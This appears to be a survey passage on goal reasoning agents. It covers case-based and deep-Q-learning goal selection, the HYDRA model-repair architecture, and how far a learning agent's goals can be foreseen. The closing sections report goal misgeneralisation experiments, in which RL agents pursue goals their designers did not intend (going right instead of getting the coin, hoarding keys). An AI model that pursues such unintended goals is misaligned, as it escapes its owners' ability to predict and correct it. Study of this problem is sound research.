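In a separate study by Hinrichs and Forbus, the agent learned when to take each action, not how to weigh its goals. The agent went bankrupt in month 5 of the first game, won the second, and kept improving until it finished the tenth with $240,000. When it lost, it used the model to trace the fall in the company's cash to the action responsible. It wrote a rule against that action in similar conditions, and by the second game it had ruled out most firings. In Q-learning, by contrast, a single bad result only lowers the action's estimated value, so the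 agent may well repeat it.

The best of these ten games included new hires, a few raises and one training course. This is a reason not to conclude from trial 4 that the company should never train anyone, though it doesn't prove that the training helped.

Comparing these few games directly with Young and Hawes's 250,000 would be unfair. A player who does nothing in the management game survives for 19 of the 20 months, whereas StarCraft has opponents, hidden information and many more goals. Someone also had to write the model, although Hinrichs and Forbus cite earlier work in which a program learned such models from demonstrations. They planned to try their method on Freeciv, a much harder strategy game.

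### Adjusting priorities after training

Young and Hawes's agent switches between profiles during a game, but the profiles don't change after training. Other researchers want the underlying motivation to keep changing. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) models a simulated robot on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation. The robot tries to keep its internal needs in balance while weighing them against preferences that change over time.

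In *La VIDA*, Addison proposes adding a motivation system to a goal reasoning agent that operates for long periods and whose original goals may stop making sense. The system adjusts gradually as the agent gains experience pursuing goals. It is meant to steer the agent towards new goals that are broadly useful, suit its existing skills and comply with social norms.

An agent that learns this way gets evidence only about the goals it pursues. If ship1 starts with too low a weight for rendering aid, it never attempts a rescue and so never gets evidence that the weight is wrong. ε-greedy selection would avoid this by sometimes choosing a goal at random, but few owners would want that on a loaded cargo ship. Hinrichs and Forbus's agent could try extreme priorities safely because it went bankrupt only in simulation.

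## Choosing subgoals with deep neural networks

A priority profile ranks an agent's goals the same way regardless of where things are on the map. If ship1 must visit nine ports before going home, the best first port depends on where the others are, so no fixed ranking can be right for every voyage. A table of Q-values could store separate values for each map, but the agent would have to learn every map from scratch.

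A neural network can avoid this problem. It computes an output from an input through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs are close to correct. Because the network uses the same numbers for every input, it can estimate the value of a goal on a map not in its training data. In the systems described here, a network replaces the case base for selecting goals, while a symbolic planner still works out how to achieve the chosen goal.

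### Imitating a program in Minecraft

In an early example, Bonanno, Roberts and colleagues (2016), a team that included Aha, trained a network to choose subgoals for an agent in a maze in Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks. *Goal Reasoning by Selecting Subgoals with Deep Q-Learning* (Núñez-Molina, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. The network received an image of the current state and chose one of four subgoals, which were the same in every state. A hand-coded expert procedure labeled each training example with the correct subgoal.

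This makes goal selection a classification task. Like the Watson-inspired selector for Wargus, the network imitated hand-written rules and got no reward, so it could not learn that another subgoal would have worked better. The advance was taking images as input, because a network can learn useful features from them, whereas Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila had to choose the features in their cases.

### Nine gems out of 23

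Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained their network without an expert, using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values that ordinary Q-learning would store in a table. They wanted to make planning fast enough for real-time use. They tested it mainly on a simplified version of the game Boulder Dash in which only the player moves. The player moves around a grid, breaks boulders with a pickaxe, collects at least nine gems and then leaves through an exit, using as few actions as possible.

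A level has 23 gems, so there are about 297 billion ways to choose nine and put them in order. Planning a route to one gem, by contrast, is easy. The agent therefore chooses one gem at a time and repeats this loop:

1. A goal formulation module lists the eligible subgoals. People tell it which kinds of object count, in this case gems, and it creates a subgoal for each tile that holds one.
2. The network estimates, for each subgoal, how many actions the agent will need to finish the level if it goes there first. The agent picks the subgoal with the lowest estimate.
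3. A program writes the state and the subgoal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A planner called FF (Fast-Forward) combines these with a description of the game's actions, which a person has written, and finds a plan.
4. The agent carries out the plan and returns to step 1.

If the planner finds no plan, the agent tries the next best subgoal. The list of subgoals changes from state to state, unlike the four in Minecraft, but it is still limited to the kinds of object that people named. Núñez-Molina and colleagues left the learning of new subgoals for later work.

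This agent selects goals but does not perform the other steps of GDA. It chooses a new subgoal only when it finishes a plan. It does not respond to unexpected events, because none occur in a deterministic game with a correct planning model. It never reconsiders its final goal of reaching the exit.

### What the network estimates

The network receives the level as a grid of tiles, each with a code for the object on it. The subgoal being evaluated is marked on its tile as if it were another kind of object. The agent runs the network once for each subgoal, moving the mark each time, so the number of subgoals can vary. Comparing 15 gems, for example, takes 15 runs. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole grid, so a detector that responds to a gem behind a row of boulders works anywhere in the level.

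Since fewer actions are better, the agent looks for the lowest Q-value instead of the highest. Training moves each estimate Q(s,g) towards

l(s,g) + γ min Q(s′,g′),

where l(s,g) is the length of the plan from state s to subgoal g, s′ is the state in which that plan ends, and the minimum is over the subgoals g′ available there.

In a hypothetical example, gem A is three actions away in a remote corner and gem B is eight actions away in the middle of a cluster. The network estimates a total of 70 actions for A and 60 for B, so the agent goes to B. From there, the lowest estimate is 45. With γ = 1, the target for B is 8 + 45 = 53, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, (60 − 53)² = 49. The estimate for B includes the actions needed to collect the later gems, although the planner only computed a route to B.

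A subgoal that the agent cannot reach, or that kills it, counts as a plan of 100 actions, and reaching the exit counts as −100.

For training data, the researchers had an agent choose subgoals at random and recorded the state, the subgoal, the length of the plan and the state that followed. They collected about 50,000 records from 100 levels of Boulder Dash. On nine other levels, the trained agent needed less than two seconds of computation per level, and its plans were about 23% longer than those FF found by itself.

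### Against planning alone and learning alone

In follow-up experiments on Boulder Dash, the group trained its agent on 100,000 records from 200 levels and tested it on 11 others. Five came with the game, and the group designed the other six to be hard for FF. They compared the agent with FF planning the whole level at once, with a one-hour limit, and with a deep Q-learning agent that chose single actions such as "up" or "left" and used no planner when it played. They also tested a version of their agent that kept the planner but chose subgoals at random.

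| Approach | Levels solved, out of 11 | Seconds of computation per solved level | Length of the network-and-planner agent's plans in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and planner | 11 | 0.5–1.6 | – |
| Random subgoals and planner | 11 | 0.3–1.0 | 60% shorter |
| FF alone, favouring short plans | 6 | 0.06–509 | 9% longer |
| FF alone, favouring speed | 7 | 0.04–813 | 15% longer |
| FF alone, shortest possible plan | 3 | 5–306 | About 72% longer |
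| Deep Q-learning alone | 1, in one attempt out of ten | 1.9 | 52 actions against 1,165 |

The length comparisons cover only the levels that both approaches solved. The 72% figure comes from the three levels where FF could find the shortest plan. The agent's plans are usable but noticeably longer than the shortest ones.

Choosing gems at random also solved every level, and it took less time than the network. The speed therefore comes from giving the planner one gem at a time, while learning makes the plans shorter. Random choice is a weak baseline for plan length. Always choosing the nearest gem would need no training and would probably produce much shorter plans than random choice, but the researchers did not test it.

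They were surprised that deep Q-learning failed when used on its own. To check for a fault, they trained it on one small, confined level, which it solved consistently. They concluded that it needed more than the million records they had given it. The deep Q-learning agent had to learn how to walk around walls, while the other agent had a planner with a written description of every action.

The researchers also call their method at least ten times more sample-efficient because it used a tenth as many records. But each record covers a whole plan, and an agent with random subgoals took about 24 actions per subgoal on the test levels. If the training levels were similar, 100,000 records represent roughly two million actions, which is more play than the other agent had. The network learned from far fewer decisions, but the agent did not spend less time playing.

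### Two games where the network helped less

Núñez-Molina and colleagues had also tested their first version on two other games, with a separate network for each. In IceAndFire, the player must collect all ten coins on the map and needs special boots to cross ice or fire. Across the nine test levels, the network's plans were only about 8% shorter than those from random subgoals, understandably, since an agent that must collect every coin can choose only the order. FF alone found the shortest possible plan for every level in 12 seconds or less. The network's plans were about 36% longer in total, so there was little reason to add a network for this game unless ten seconds was too long to wait.

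In Catapults, a player who steps on a catapult flies until something stops the flight, and dies on landing in water. Some catapults lead to places from which the exit can't be reached. The agent finished a level in 16% of attempts on average, compared with 7% for random choice. It failed all 15 attempts on two of the five easy levels, although FF alone solved each of the five in under a fifth of a second. On one hard level, the agent succeeded in a third of its attempts, while FF found no solution in an hour.

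The planner could not prevent these failures because it checked only whether the agent could reach the next subgoal. Similarly, a planner could find ship1 a good route to a port where it cannot refuel. A poor choice in Boulder Dash causes a detour, and the agent can always continue from where it is, but in Catapults it often ends the game, so the network has to be right nearly every time. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suggest that a larger training set would help.

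### Other ways to divide the work

One alternative is to learn the lower layer as well. In *Deep Goal Reasoning*, Yuan and Munoz-Avila (2021) analyse systems in which one learned layer selects goals and another learns the actions that achieve them, following a 2016 design by Kulkarni and colleagues. They use formal grammars to determine which sequences of states two variants of the design can produce. Such systems need no hand-written planning model, whereas Núñez-Molina and colleagues had to create one for each game. But without a planner, the agent can no longer find out before it starts acting that a goal is unreachable.

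Other researchers have replaced the list of subgoals with a network that generates them. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes kSubS, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to propose subgoals and a classical best-first search to explore them. kSubS achieved state-of-the-art results on INT, a benchmark for proving mathematical inequalities.

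*TGPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that do household tasks. A learned policy writes a subgoal in PDDL for each part of the task. To set a table, for example, it first produces (holding agent_0 tablecloth_20) and then (item_on_surface tablecloth_20 dining_table_18). The policy can combine any predicate with any object, so its vocabulary limits the goals it can form, as with EISBot's lists of counts. Because each subgoal is a formal statement, a program can check whether the robot has achieved it.

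The planner can also handle the higher level. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines deep reinforcement learning with Metric-FF, a version of FF that handles numbers. The planner looks for the sequence of symbolic steps with the highest total reward. The learner uses options, which are skills that each run for several actions. A person can read the reasons for the sequence in the planning model, provided the model is right about what each skill achieves.

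*LOOP* (2025) sorts earlier combinations of networks and planners into four groups: networks that write whole plans, networks that guide a classical planner, networks that translate ordinary language into a planning language, and systems that choose between neural and symbolic methods for each problem. Deep Q-learning over subgoals is closest to the second group. According to *LOOP*, the parts of such systems do not learn from each other. It proposes a system in which networks suggest plans, symbolic components check them, and both learn from the exchange. In Boulder Dash, the planner's results trained the network before the test, but the planner itself never changed.

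### Networks and case bases as goal selectors

Núñez-Molina and colleagues believe that their method scales better to large state spaces than the case-based Q-learning of Jaidee and colleagues, because a network can generalise. They did not run the two methods on the same task. The argument is sound for a table that stores a value for each exact state, since moving one gem by one tile creates a new state with no stored value. LGDA avoided this problem only because its goal values did not depend on the state.

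A nearest-neighbour case base also generalises if its measure of similarity is good. People or feedback have to establish which details matter for the case base, as with the fishing boats in the storm example, while a network learns this from the training data. What it learns applies to new levels of the same game, but there is no evidence that it carries over to a new game, because the researchers trained a separate network for each of the three games.

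Case bases need far less data than deep networks. T-ARTUE needed at most 15 trials and the selector for Wargus at most 40 cases, while the network for Boulder Dash used 50,000 records or more. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone with a simulator can generate 50,000 records overnight, which isn't possible with one real ship. Corrections are also easier with cases, since T-ARTUE only has to change a few weights. To correct a network, an engineer would usually add examples and train it further, which may change its choices in other situations.

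Neither kind of selector can always detect an unfamiliar situation, but a case-based agent can at least measure the distance to its closest case, which T-ARTUE used to decide when to ask. The network outputs a number for any grid, with no indication of how unusual that grid is. In their follow-up, the researchers proposed that the network also predict how uncertain each subgoal is, so that the agent could avoid risky ones and choose again when a plan went wrong. This would estimate the chance that a plan fails, for example because something blocks the path, but it would not necessarily show that the level was unlike anything in the training data.

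An agent that chooses goals from a case base can explain a choice by showing the past situation it relied on and the weight of each matching fact. A table of Q-values explains less, because it shows that one goal has earned more reward than another after a given discrepancy but keeps no record of the games that produced those values. A reviewer could still print LGDA's whole table and see which goal has the highest value in every entry, but could not list every choice of a network that accepts any arrangement of a 26×13 grid.

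The network's estimates are easier to interpret than most because they are based on numbers of actions, which a person can count. In the first version, if the network estimates 60 actions for gem B and 70 for gem A, a reviewer can let the agent play on from each and compare. The estimates include the bonus of −100 for the exit, but that does not affect the difference. The follow-up version's estimates are harder to interpret because it used γ = 0.7, which worked best. The plan for the fifth subgoal therefore counts for only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of its length, and the estimate is no longer a forecast of total actions. Even a correct forecast does not show which features of the level produced it. The network may rely on a pattern that happened to go with short routes in training but doesn't elsewhere, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation.

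Using a planner makes the goal visible, since the agent has to state it in PDDL before it moves. When a network chooses actions directly, researchers have to search inside the network for its target. In earlier work on a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, researchers identified channels (grids of numbers inside the network) that tracked the cheese, and they could redirect the agent by disabling some of them. The forum post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* sets out to extend this work to Heist, a game where the agent collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem, to study how a network selects among several targets. In Boulder Dash, anyone can read the selected target from the planner's input, and only the reasons for the choice remain hidden in the network.

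## Repairing expectations when the world changes

The Boulder Dash agent could rely on its planning model because the rules of the game never changed. A ship's performance, however, can change over years at sea. If weed grows on ship1's hull and slows it by a fifth, a model that was right when the ship was new will predict the wrong position after every leg. FoolMeTwice learned events that were missing from its model from the start, but here a correct model has become wrong. LGDA's learned probabilities would eventually adjust, but only for the states and actions the agent tried again.

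HYDRA is an architecture for agents that detect such changes and correct their own planning models. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) tests HYDRA's repair method on a single control problem. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole architecture and tests it in three domains. The second paper defines a "novelty" as an unexpected change that permanently alters the environment or how the agent interacts with it. Noise and chance don't count, because a good model should already allow for them.

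### Scoring the mismatch

HYDRA's models use PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can describe continuous processes, such as the flight of a ball, and events outside the agent's control. Such a model contains numbers, for instance the strength of gravity or the mass of a cart. The agent acts in episodes, each of which runs from a starting state to an end, such as a won or lost game. After an episode, it simulates its plan with the model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones:

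C = (1/n) · Σ γⁱ · ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖

C is the inconsistency score, n is the length of the record, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later errors less weight, because small errors from sensors and rounding build up during an episode. If C exceeds a threshold, the agent treats this as a sign that the world has changed.

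People choose the measure of distance and the threshold for each domain:

| Domain | Task | What the score measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Push a cart so that the pole on it stays upright for 200 steps | Errors in the position of the cart and the angle of the pole | 0.009 |
| ScienceBirds | Kill pigs by launching birds at them, as in Angry Birds | 50 for each pig whose fate differs from the prediction, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 |
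| PogoStick | Gather materials in Minecraft and craft a pogo stick | Mainly the error in the number of objects | 2 |

HYDRA's model of CartPole++ is nearly exact, so it starts a repair after one episode with a mismatch score above the threshold. In ScienceBirds, the agent sometimes misses even when nothing has changed, and one pig that survives unexpectedly raises the score to five times the threshold, so HYDRA waits until the mismatch has lasted for more than three episodes in a row.

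The ScienceBirds agent also watches for objects it can't classify and for unexpected rewards. A neural network trained on unchanged levels predicts the reward for each shot, and a large error suggests a change. Mohan and colleagues measured how often a shot from a changed level produced a larger error than one from an unchanged level, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 91% of the time when gravity stopped acting on the birds, but less than 55% of the time for five of the nine changes they tried, including a storm that blew the birds off course.

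### Searching for a better model

After HYDRA declares a change, it searches for edits to its model that would have made it predict what it observed. People choose which numbers in the model it may edit and set a step size for each. Each edit moves one number up or down by one step. The search starts from the unedited model and tries each possible edit on its own, simulating the old plan again to score the result. It then extends the most promising candidate with another edit, and stops when a score falls below the threshold. A candidate is promising if it has a low score and few edits, so the search favours simple repairs.

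In an invented example, an agent drops a ball from a tower. Its model sets gravity at 10 m/s² and assumes the ball starts from rest, so it predicts the ball will fall 5, 20 and 45 metres after one, two and three seconds. But gravity has risen to 12 m/s², so the ball falls 6, 24 and 54 metres. With γ = 0.5, the score is (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 9)/3, or about 0.88. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the agent begins a repair. It may edit gravity or the ball's initial speed, both in steps of 1.

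| Edits | Predicted fall after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 20, 45 | 0.88 |
| Gravity +1 | 5.5, 22, 49.5 | 0.44 |
| Speed +1 | 6, 22, 48 | 0.42 |
| Speed +2 | 7, 24, 51 | 0.29 |
| Gravity +1, speed +1 | 6.5, 24, 52.5 | 0.15 |
| Gravity +2 | 6, 24, 54 | 0 |

After one edit, a higher starting speed looks slightly better than stronger gravity, so the search extends the speed edit first. Combining the two brings the score down to 0.15, but any further edit to the combination makes the score worse. The search eventually goes back to the gravity edit, adds a second step and reaches 0. With a threshold of 0.2, it would have stopped at the combination, which is nearly right for three seconds but off by 40 metres after ten.

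Mohan and colleagues also built a focused version of the search, in which a repair can change only one number, so in the example it would never consider the misleading combination. It was also faster when the researchers made the cart in CartPole++ ten times heavier, taking 1.34 seconds on average to find a repair, compared with 19 seconds for the general search. The researchers assume that only one thing has changed, and defend this by analogy with faulty machines, where two independent parts rarely fail at the same time.

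### How well HYDRA recovered

The researchers introduced one change per trial, between episodes, and did not tell the agent.

| Domain | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Cart ten times heavier | Reward fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes |
| CartPole++ | Pushes twice as strong | Reward fell by 80–90% and recovered fully within a couple of episodes |
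| CartPole++ | Gravity raised from 9.81 to 20 m/s² | No significant drop and no repair |
| CartPole++ | Gravity raised to 40 m/s² | Slightly lower reward; one attempted repair in 30% of trials |
| CartPole++ | Gravity raised to 80 m/s² | The agent lost control and kept trying to repair its model without success |
| ScienceBirds | Stronger gravity after episode 7 | Performance recovered by episode 28, much sooner in some trials than in others |
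| PogoStick | Trees yield two, three or five times as many logs | The agent corrected its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

Doubling gravity barely mattered in CartPole++, probably because gravity has little effect on a pole that the agent keeps nearly upright. HYDRA detects only changes that affect what the agent is doing at the time.

Mohan and colleagues also used the heavier cart for their main comparison with other agents. A version of HYDRA without repair never recovered. Two deep Q-learning agents fell to about 20% of the maximum reward, and the one that kept learning had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes. HYDRA had to correct one number while the network had to adjust a whole policy, which shows the value of a model with separate parts. But HYDRA also started with the equations of motion and a list of the numbers that might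 change, including the mass of the cart. A learner given the same information would have made a closer comparison. Mohan and colleagues also say they chose changes they expected their method to handle.

The PogoStick evaluation compared the agent only with its own earlier score. Some of the gain may have come from the extra logs, which would have saved work even for an agent with the old model.

HYDRA's repairs are easy to interpret. When the cart's mass increased from 1 to 10, HYDRA reported an increase of 9 in the mass and no other change. When the pushes became twice as strong, it estimated a force of 20 or 21 newtons, and the true value was 20.

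The earlier experiments show that the search for a repair can settle, at least for a while, on a change that did not happen, so not every repair should be treated as a diagnosis. Piotrowski and colleagues changed two numbers at once, combining a longer pole with either stronger gravity or a lighter cart. The agent returned to its best performance in about 20 episodes, but each of the two repairs they give as examples changes only one number. One raises gravity by 1, although gravity had risen by about 2.2 in one test and not at all in the other. These may have been intermediate repairs, because the agent can correct its model again after later episodes.

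### Handing the gap to a learner

HYDRA can adjust a numerical value, but it can't work out what to do with an unfamiliar object. Parashar, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards life-long adaptive agents*, use reinforcement learning to handle such objects. Their agent operates in a two-room Minecraft arena and has a stored plan for fetching a gold block from the second room. Then somebody replaces the open door between the rooms with a glass wall, and the agent's model contains nothing about glass.

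The agent plans with HTNs, as ARTUE did, and stores each successful plan with the laser scans it recorded along the way. These scans are its expectations. Each scan divides the space around the agent into small cells and records whether each cell is free, occupied or unknown, and what material the laser hit. The agent can notice that a previously free cell is now occupied even if it has no symbol for glass.

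A metareasoner, the part of the program that monitors the agent's planning, compares the new scans with the stored ones. To ignore irrelevant differences, it checks only the space the agent's body has to pass through. A single differing cell in that space triggers the handover to Q-learning.

The metareasoner then gives the learner its goals, which are the states from which a later part of the old plan can continue. The learner only has to reach one of them, so it doesn't need to learn the whole route to the gold. It loses one point for every action, reduced by a random amount of up to half a point if the action makes the scene more like the one the agent remembers. Once the learner has found a policy that works, the agent stores it as a new HTN method. The method's precondition is the state in which the mismatch occurred, and its outcome is the state in which the old plan can resume. The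 planner can use this method the next time the agent encounters a glass wall in the same situation.

Q-learning with the gold as its only goal failed in all 1,000 iterations. Parashar and colleagues therefore gave the comparison learner the same intermediate goals and withheld only the discounts. The learner with discounts did significantly better, judging by its value estimates, an indirect measure of success. The intermediate goals may have mattered more than the discounts, since no learner succeeded without intermediate goals.

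A second experiment gives more direct evidence. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can of cola after the researchers had put cubes in its way. With the discounts, the arm began to succeed consistently about 750 episodes sooner than the comparison learner. It also learned to clear the path in the fewest possible moves, which the comparison learner had not done after 3,000 episodes. The discounts did little to help the arm learn where on the table to put the cubes.

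The method assumes that sensors are perfect and that changes only add objects. On a real robot, a trigger that responds to one differing cell would fire constantly. The researchers suggest that the agent should learn how much difference is harmless.

### Repairs that can express more

Later methods can repair more than a list of numbers. Aharoni, Benyamin and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Novelties in Numeric Planning*, point out that HYDRA leaves the structure of each action unchanged. In one of their test domains, based on the pogo stick task, cutting wood normally yields one log. After one of their changes, it yields 0.05 logs for every tree on the map, so no fixed number is right both when there are 100 trees and the agent gets five logs, and when there are 40 and it gets two.

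One agent collects the transitions that its model predicted wrongly and fits a new formula to them by linear regression. Using more variables, or products of variables, lets it capture more complicated changes but requires more data. The agent can therefore fit several kinds of formula and choose the one that best matches its observations. This let it learn complicated changes without needing more data for simple ones. The method requires a deterministic world whose complete state the agent can observe.

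Other systems add whole actions to the model. *NovelGym* (2024), which provides a test environment for such agents, describes SPOTTER as learning new planning operators when a change leaves the planner without a solution. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, also combine planning with learning to discover new operators and the policies that carry them out. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Coltrane*, aim to characterise a change quickly, from the few observations available immediately after it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines the problem in software agents that work through a computer's command line.

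### Revise the model or change the goal

Repairing a model removes the discrepancy that would have prompted a GDA agent to reconsider its goals, as when ship1 learned that swell slows it down. When ship1 falls short of a waypoint, it can lower its expectations for the next leg, or it can keep its model and adopt a goal that deals with the cause. The right choice depends on whether the cause will last and whether it is dangerous.

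| Why the ship is slow | Revise the model? | Adopt a new goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Weed on the hull | Yes | No |
| A storm | No, it will pass | Yes, take shelter |
| A leak | Yes, the ship will stay slow until someone repairs it | Yes, stop the leak |
| A brief contrary current | No | No |

HYDRA's rule of waiting for several bad episodes in ScienceBirds helps an agent decide whether to revise its model. It doesn't help the agent decide what to do about its goals, because a mismatch can persist without being dangerous, and a danger may leave no time to wait. HYDRA also compares predictions with observations only after an episode ends, which could be too late on a ship, where an episode might be a whole voyage.

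An agent that revises its model too readily can adjust the model to fit an anomaly that it should have responded to. Suppose ship1 is taking on water and loses half a knot of speed on each leg. After every leg, the agent lowers the speed in its model by half a knot, and the repaired model fits the latest observations perfectly. After ten legs, the ship has slowed from 10 knots to 5, and the agent has an accurate model of the ship's speed but has never considered looking for a leak. It could avoid this by keeping the original speed and comparing it with the repaired one, since ten corrections in the same direction are themselves an anomaly.

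More expressive repairs make this error easier to make. A program that can fit only a constant will eventually fail to match a worsening leak, which could alert the agent, but one that can fit a formula may predict the ship's decline accurately and so give no such warning.

An agent can also be too slow to revise its model. If the hull is covered in weed, ship1 will be late on every leg. If its rules treat lateness as a sign of a storm, it will keep taking shelter and may never deliver its cargo. Lowering the expected speed would solve the problem, because only an additional delay would then count as a discrepancy.

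Parashar and colleagues' agent can also change the world until its old plan works again. The discounts encourage this by rewarding the agent for restoring what it remembers. That is sensible if the obstacle is litter, but not if someone put up a glass wall to keep the agent out. The researchers had to rule out some unwanted solutions by hand, counting an attempt as a failure if the agent broke the walls or floor of the room.

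HYDRA can also change the order of its goals, though only within a list that people supply. Mohan and colleagues tested this on a ScienceBirds level with two pigs and two birds. The agent normally shot at the lower pig first, but in the changed level this brought down a platform that blocked every shot at the other pig. An agent that couldn't reorder its goals stopped winning. HYDRA moved its first target to the end of the list and won about half its games, losing the rest mainly because the pig on the platform was hard to hit. Changing the model's gravity value would not have solved this problem. But HYDRA moves the top goal to the end regardless of why the agent failed, and Mohan and colleagues give no general criterion for choosing between reordering goals and repairing the model.

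Their experiments could not show what an agent loses by absorbing an anomaly into its model, because the task stayed the same after every change and success meant performing it well again. They list a change in the agent's purpose as one kind of novelty, but none of their three domains includes it. The closest case was CartPole++ with gravity at 80 m/s², which made the pole impossible to balance. The agent had no other goal, so it kept repairing its model.

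A GDA agent could use a repair as an explanation and formulate a goal from it. For example, if the repair lowered the power of ship1's engine, the agent could ask for a tow. The CartPole experiments suggest that the agent should check the repair first, since a flooded hold could cause the same loss of speed.

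## How far the goals of a learning agent can be foreseen

A ship that repairs its planning model, re-ranks its goals and stores new cases on every voyage comes home with knowledge that its owner never reviewed. An owner who wants to know in advance what the ship will try to do has three things to ask:

1. Can people list every goal the agent could adopt?
2. Can they predict which goal it will adopt in a given situation?
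3. Will it choose the same goal in that situation after more learning?

Someone who can list the goals an agent might adopt may not be able to predict when it will adopt them. Aha mentions that the United States' stated objective was peace with the Axis powers until 7 December 1941. Anyone could have listed war as a goal the government might adopt, but predicting when it would do so was much harder.

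### Six agents compared

| Agent | Can people list its goals? | Can they predict a choice? | Will the choice stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUE (hand-written rules) | Yes, by type | Yes, if they know what the agent believes | Until someone edits its knowledge |
| T-ARTUE (cases from an expert) | Yes, by type | By calculating similarities, except when it decides to ask | Not while the expert is teaching it |
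| EISBot, 2012 version (cases from replays) | No | By searching the library | As long as the library stays the same |
| LGDA (Q-values) | Yes, all five | Usually the goal with the highest value | Not while it is learning |
| GDA-C (Q-values) | Not before training ends | Usually the goal with the highest value | Not while it is learning |
| Boulder Dash agent (neural network) | Yes, one for each gem | Only by running the network | Yes, once training is over |

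EISBot's goals are combinations of unit counts, and there are far too many to list. But its library doesn't change during play and its nearest-neighbour search involves no chance, so the same state always gives the same goal, and anyone who knows the state can calculate it. LGDA has only five goals, which are easy to list, but its choice among them changes with experience and is therefore harder to predict. GDA-C takes its goals from trajectories, so they can't all be listed until it has finished training.

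To predict which goal ARTUE will choose, a reviewer has to read its principles and also work out whether it will attribute a delay to a storm or to the engine.

Running the Boulder Dash network on one level gives a reliable answer for that level, but it tells the reviewer little about the next.

### Random choices and narrow leads

LGDA and GDA-C choose goals by ε-greedy selection, so some of their choices are random by design. Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are five goals. The agent then chooses at random at 10% of discrepancies, and four-fifths of those choices are goals other than the highest-valued one, so it adopts a lower-valued goal at 8% of discrepancies. The probability that it does so at least once in 20 discrepancies is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. If only one of the four lower-valued goals is dangerous, the agent adopts it at 2% of discrepancies, and the probability that it does so at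 least once in 20 is about a third.

Setting ε to zero removes this uncertainty, but the agent then stops exploring, and its choice of goal can still change as it learns. Suppose ship1 is late in a rising swell and has an estimate of 10 for pressing on and 9 for sheltering. The learning rate is 0.1, and γ is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. The ship presses on, damages some cargo and receives a reward of −5. The estimate for pressing on changes by 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = −1.5 and falls to 8.5. Sheltering now has the higher estimate, so the ship will shelter the next time the same discrepancy occurs.

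It is possible to see such changes coming. If the leading goal has value v₁ and the runner-up has value v₂, a single reward r reverses their order when

r < [v₂ − (1 − α)v₁]/α.

For values of 10 and 9 this gives r < 0, so any negative reward would have been enough. For values of 12 and 9, the reward would have had to be below −18. LGDA's table has 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 combinations of a current goal and a discrepancy, and a program could easily list the ones where an ordinary bad result would change the choice. With γ above 0 the list would be less reliable, because each estimate would also depend on the estimates for the next situation.

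When the estimates for two goals are close, identical agents can also come to choose different goals, so an owner who has studied only one agent could be wrong about the other. Suppose two copies of ship1 start with estimates of 10 for pressing on and 9 for sheltering, and pressing on will bring each of them one reward of −5 and one of 25. The first ship gets the −5 first. Its estimate for pressing on falls to 8.5, so it switches to sheltering and never gets the 25 unless it presses on at random. The second ship gets the 25 first, which raises its estimate to 11.5. The −5 then lowers it to 9.85, which is still above 9, so this ship continues to press on.

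### When the expectation changes and the rule does not

If an agent is still learning its expectations, its goals can change even when its rule for selecting them stays the same. A reviewer who has checked that rule and made sure it can't change may therefore still be surprised by the agent's goals.

LGDA is an extreme example. Suppose its army has one archer, and the highest-value goal whenever the number of archers differs from what it expected is to attack long-range enemies first. The archer has survived six times and died five after a certain order in a certain state, so the agent expects it to survive. If the archer dies, the agent switches to attacking long-range enemies first.

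Now suppose the archer dies in the next two battles and the goal values stay fixed. The agent has now seen seven deaths and six survivals, so it expects the archer to die. A death is no longer a discrepancy, and the agent keeps its goal when one occurs. If the archer survives, the number of archers differs from the expectation. Because LGDA ignores the direction of a difference, it looks up the same entry as before and switches to attacking long-range enemies. The change in expectation alone has swapped the agent's responses to the two outcomes.

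An agent with hand-written principles can also change in this way, as ship1 did when it added a leak to its planning model. Changed priorities have a similar effect at the other end of the loop.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Experiments with deep reinforcement learning show that the owner can also be wrong about what the agent learned in training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

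*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward didn't favour learning either goal over the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

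In another of their experiments, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

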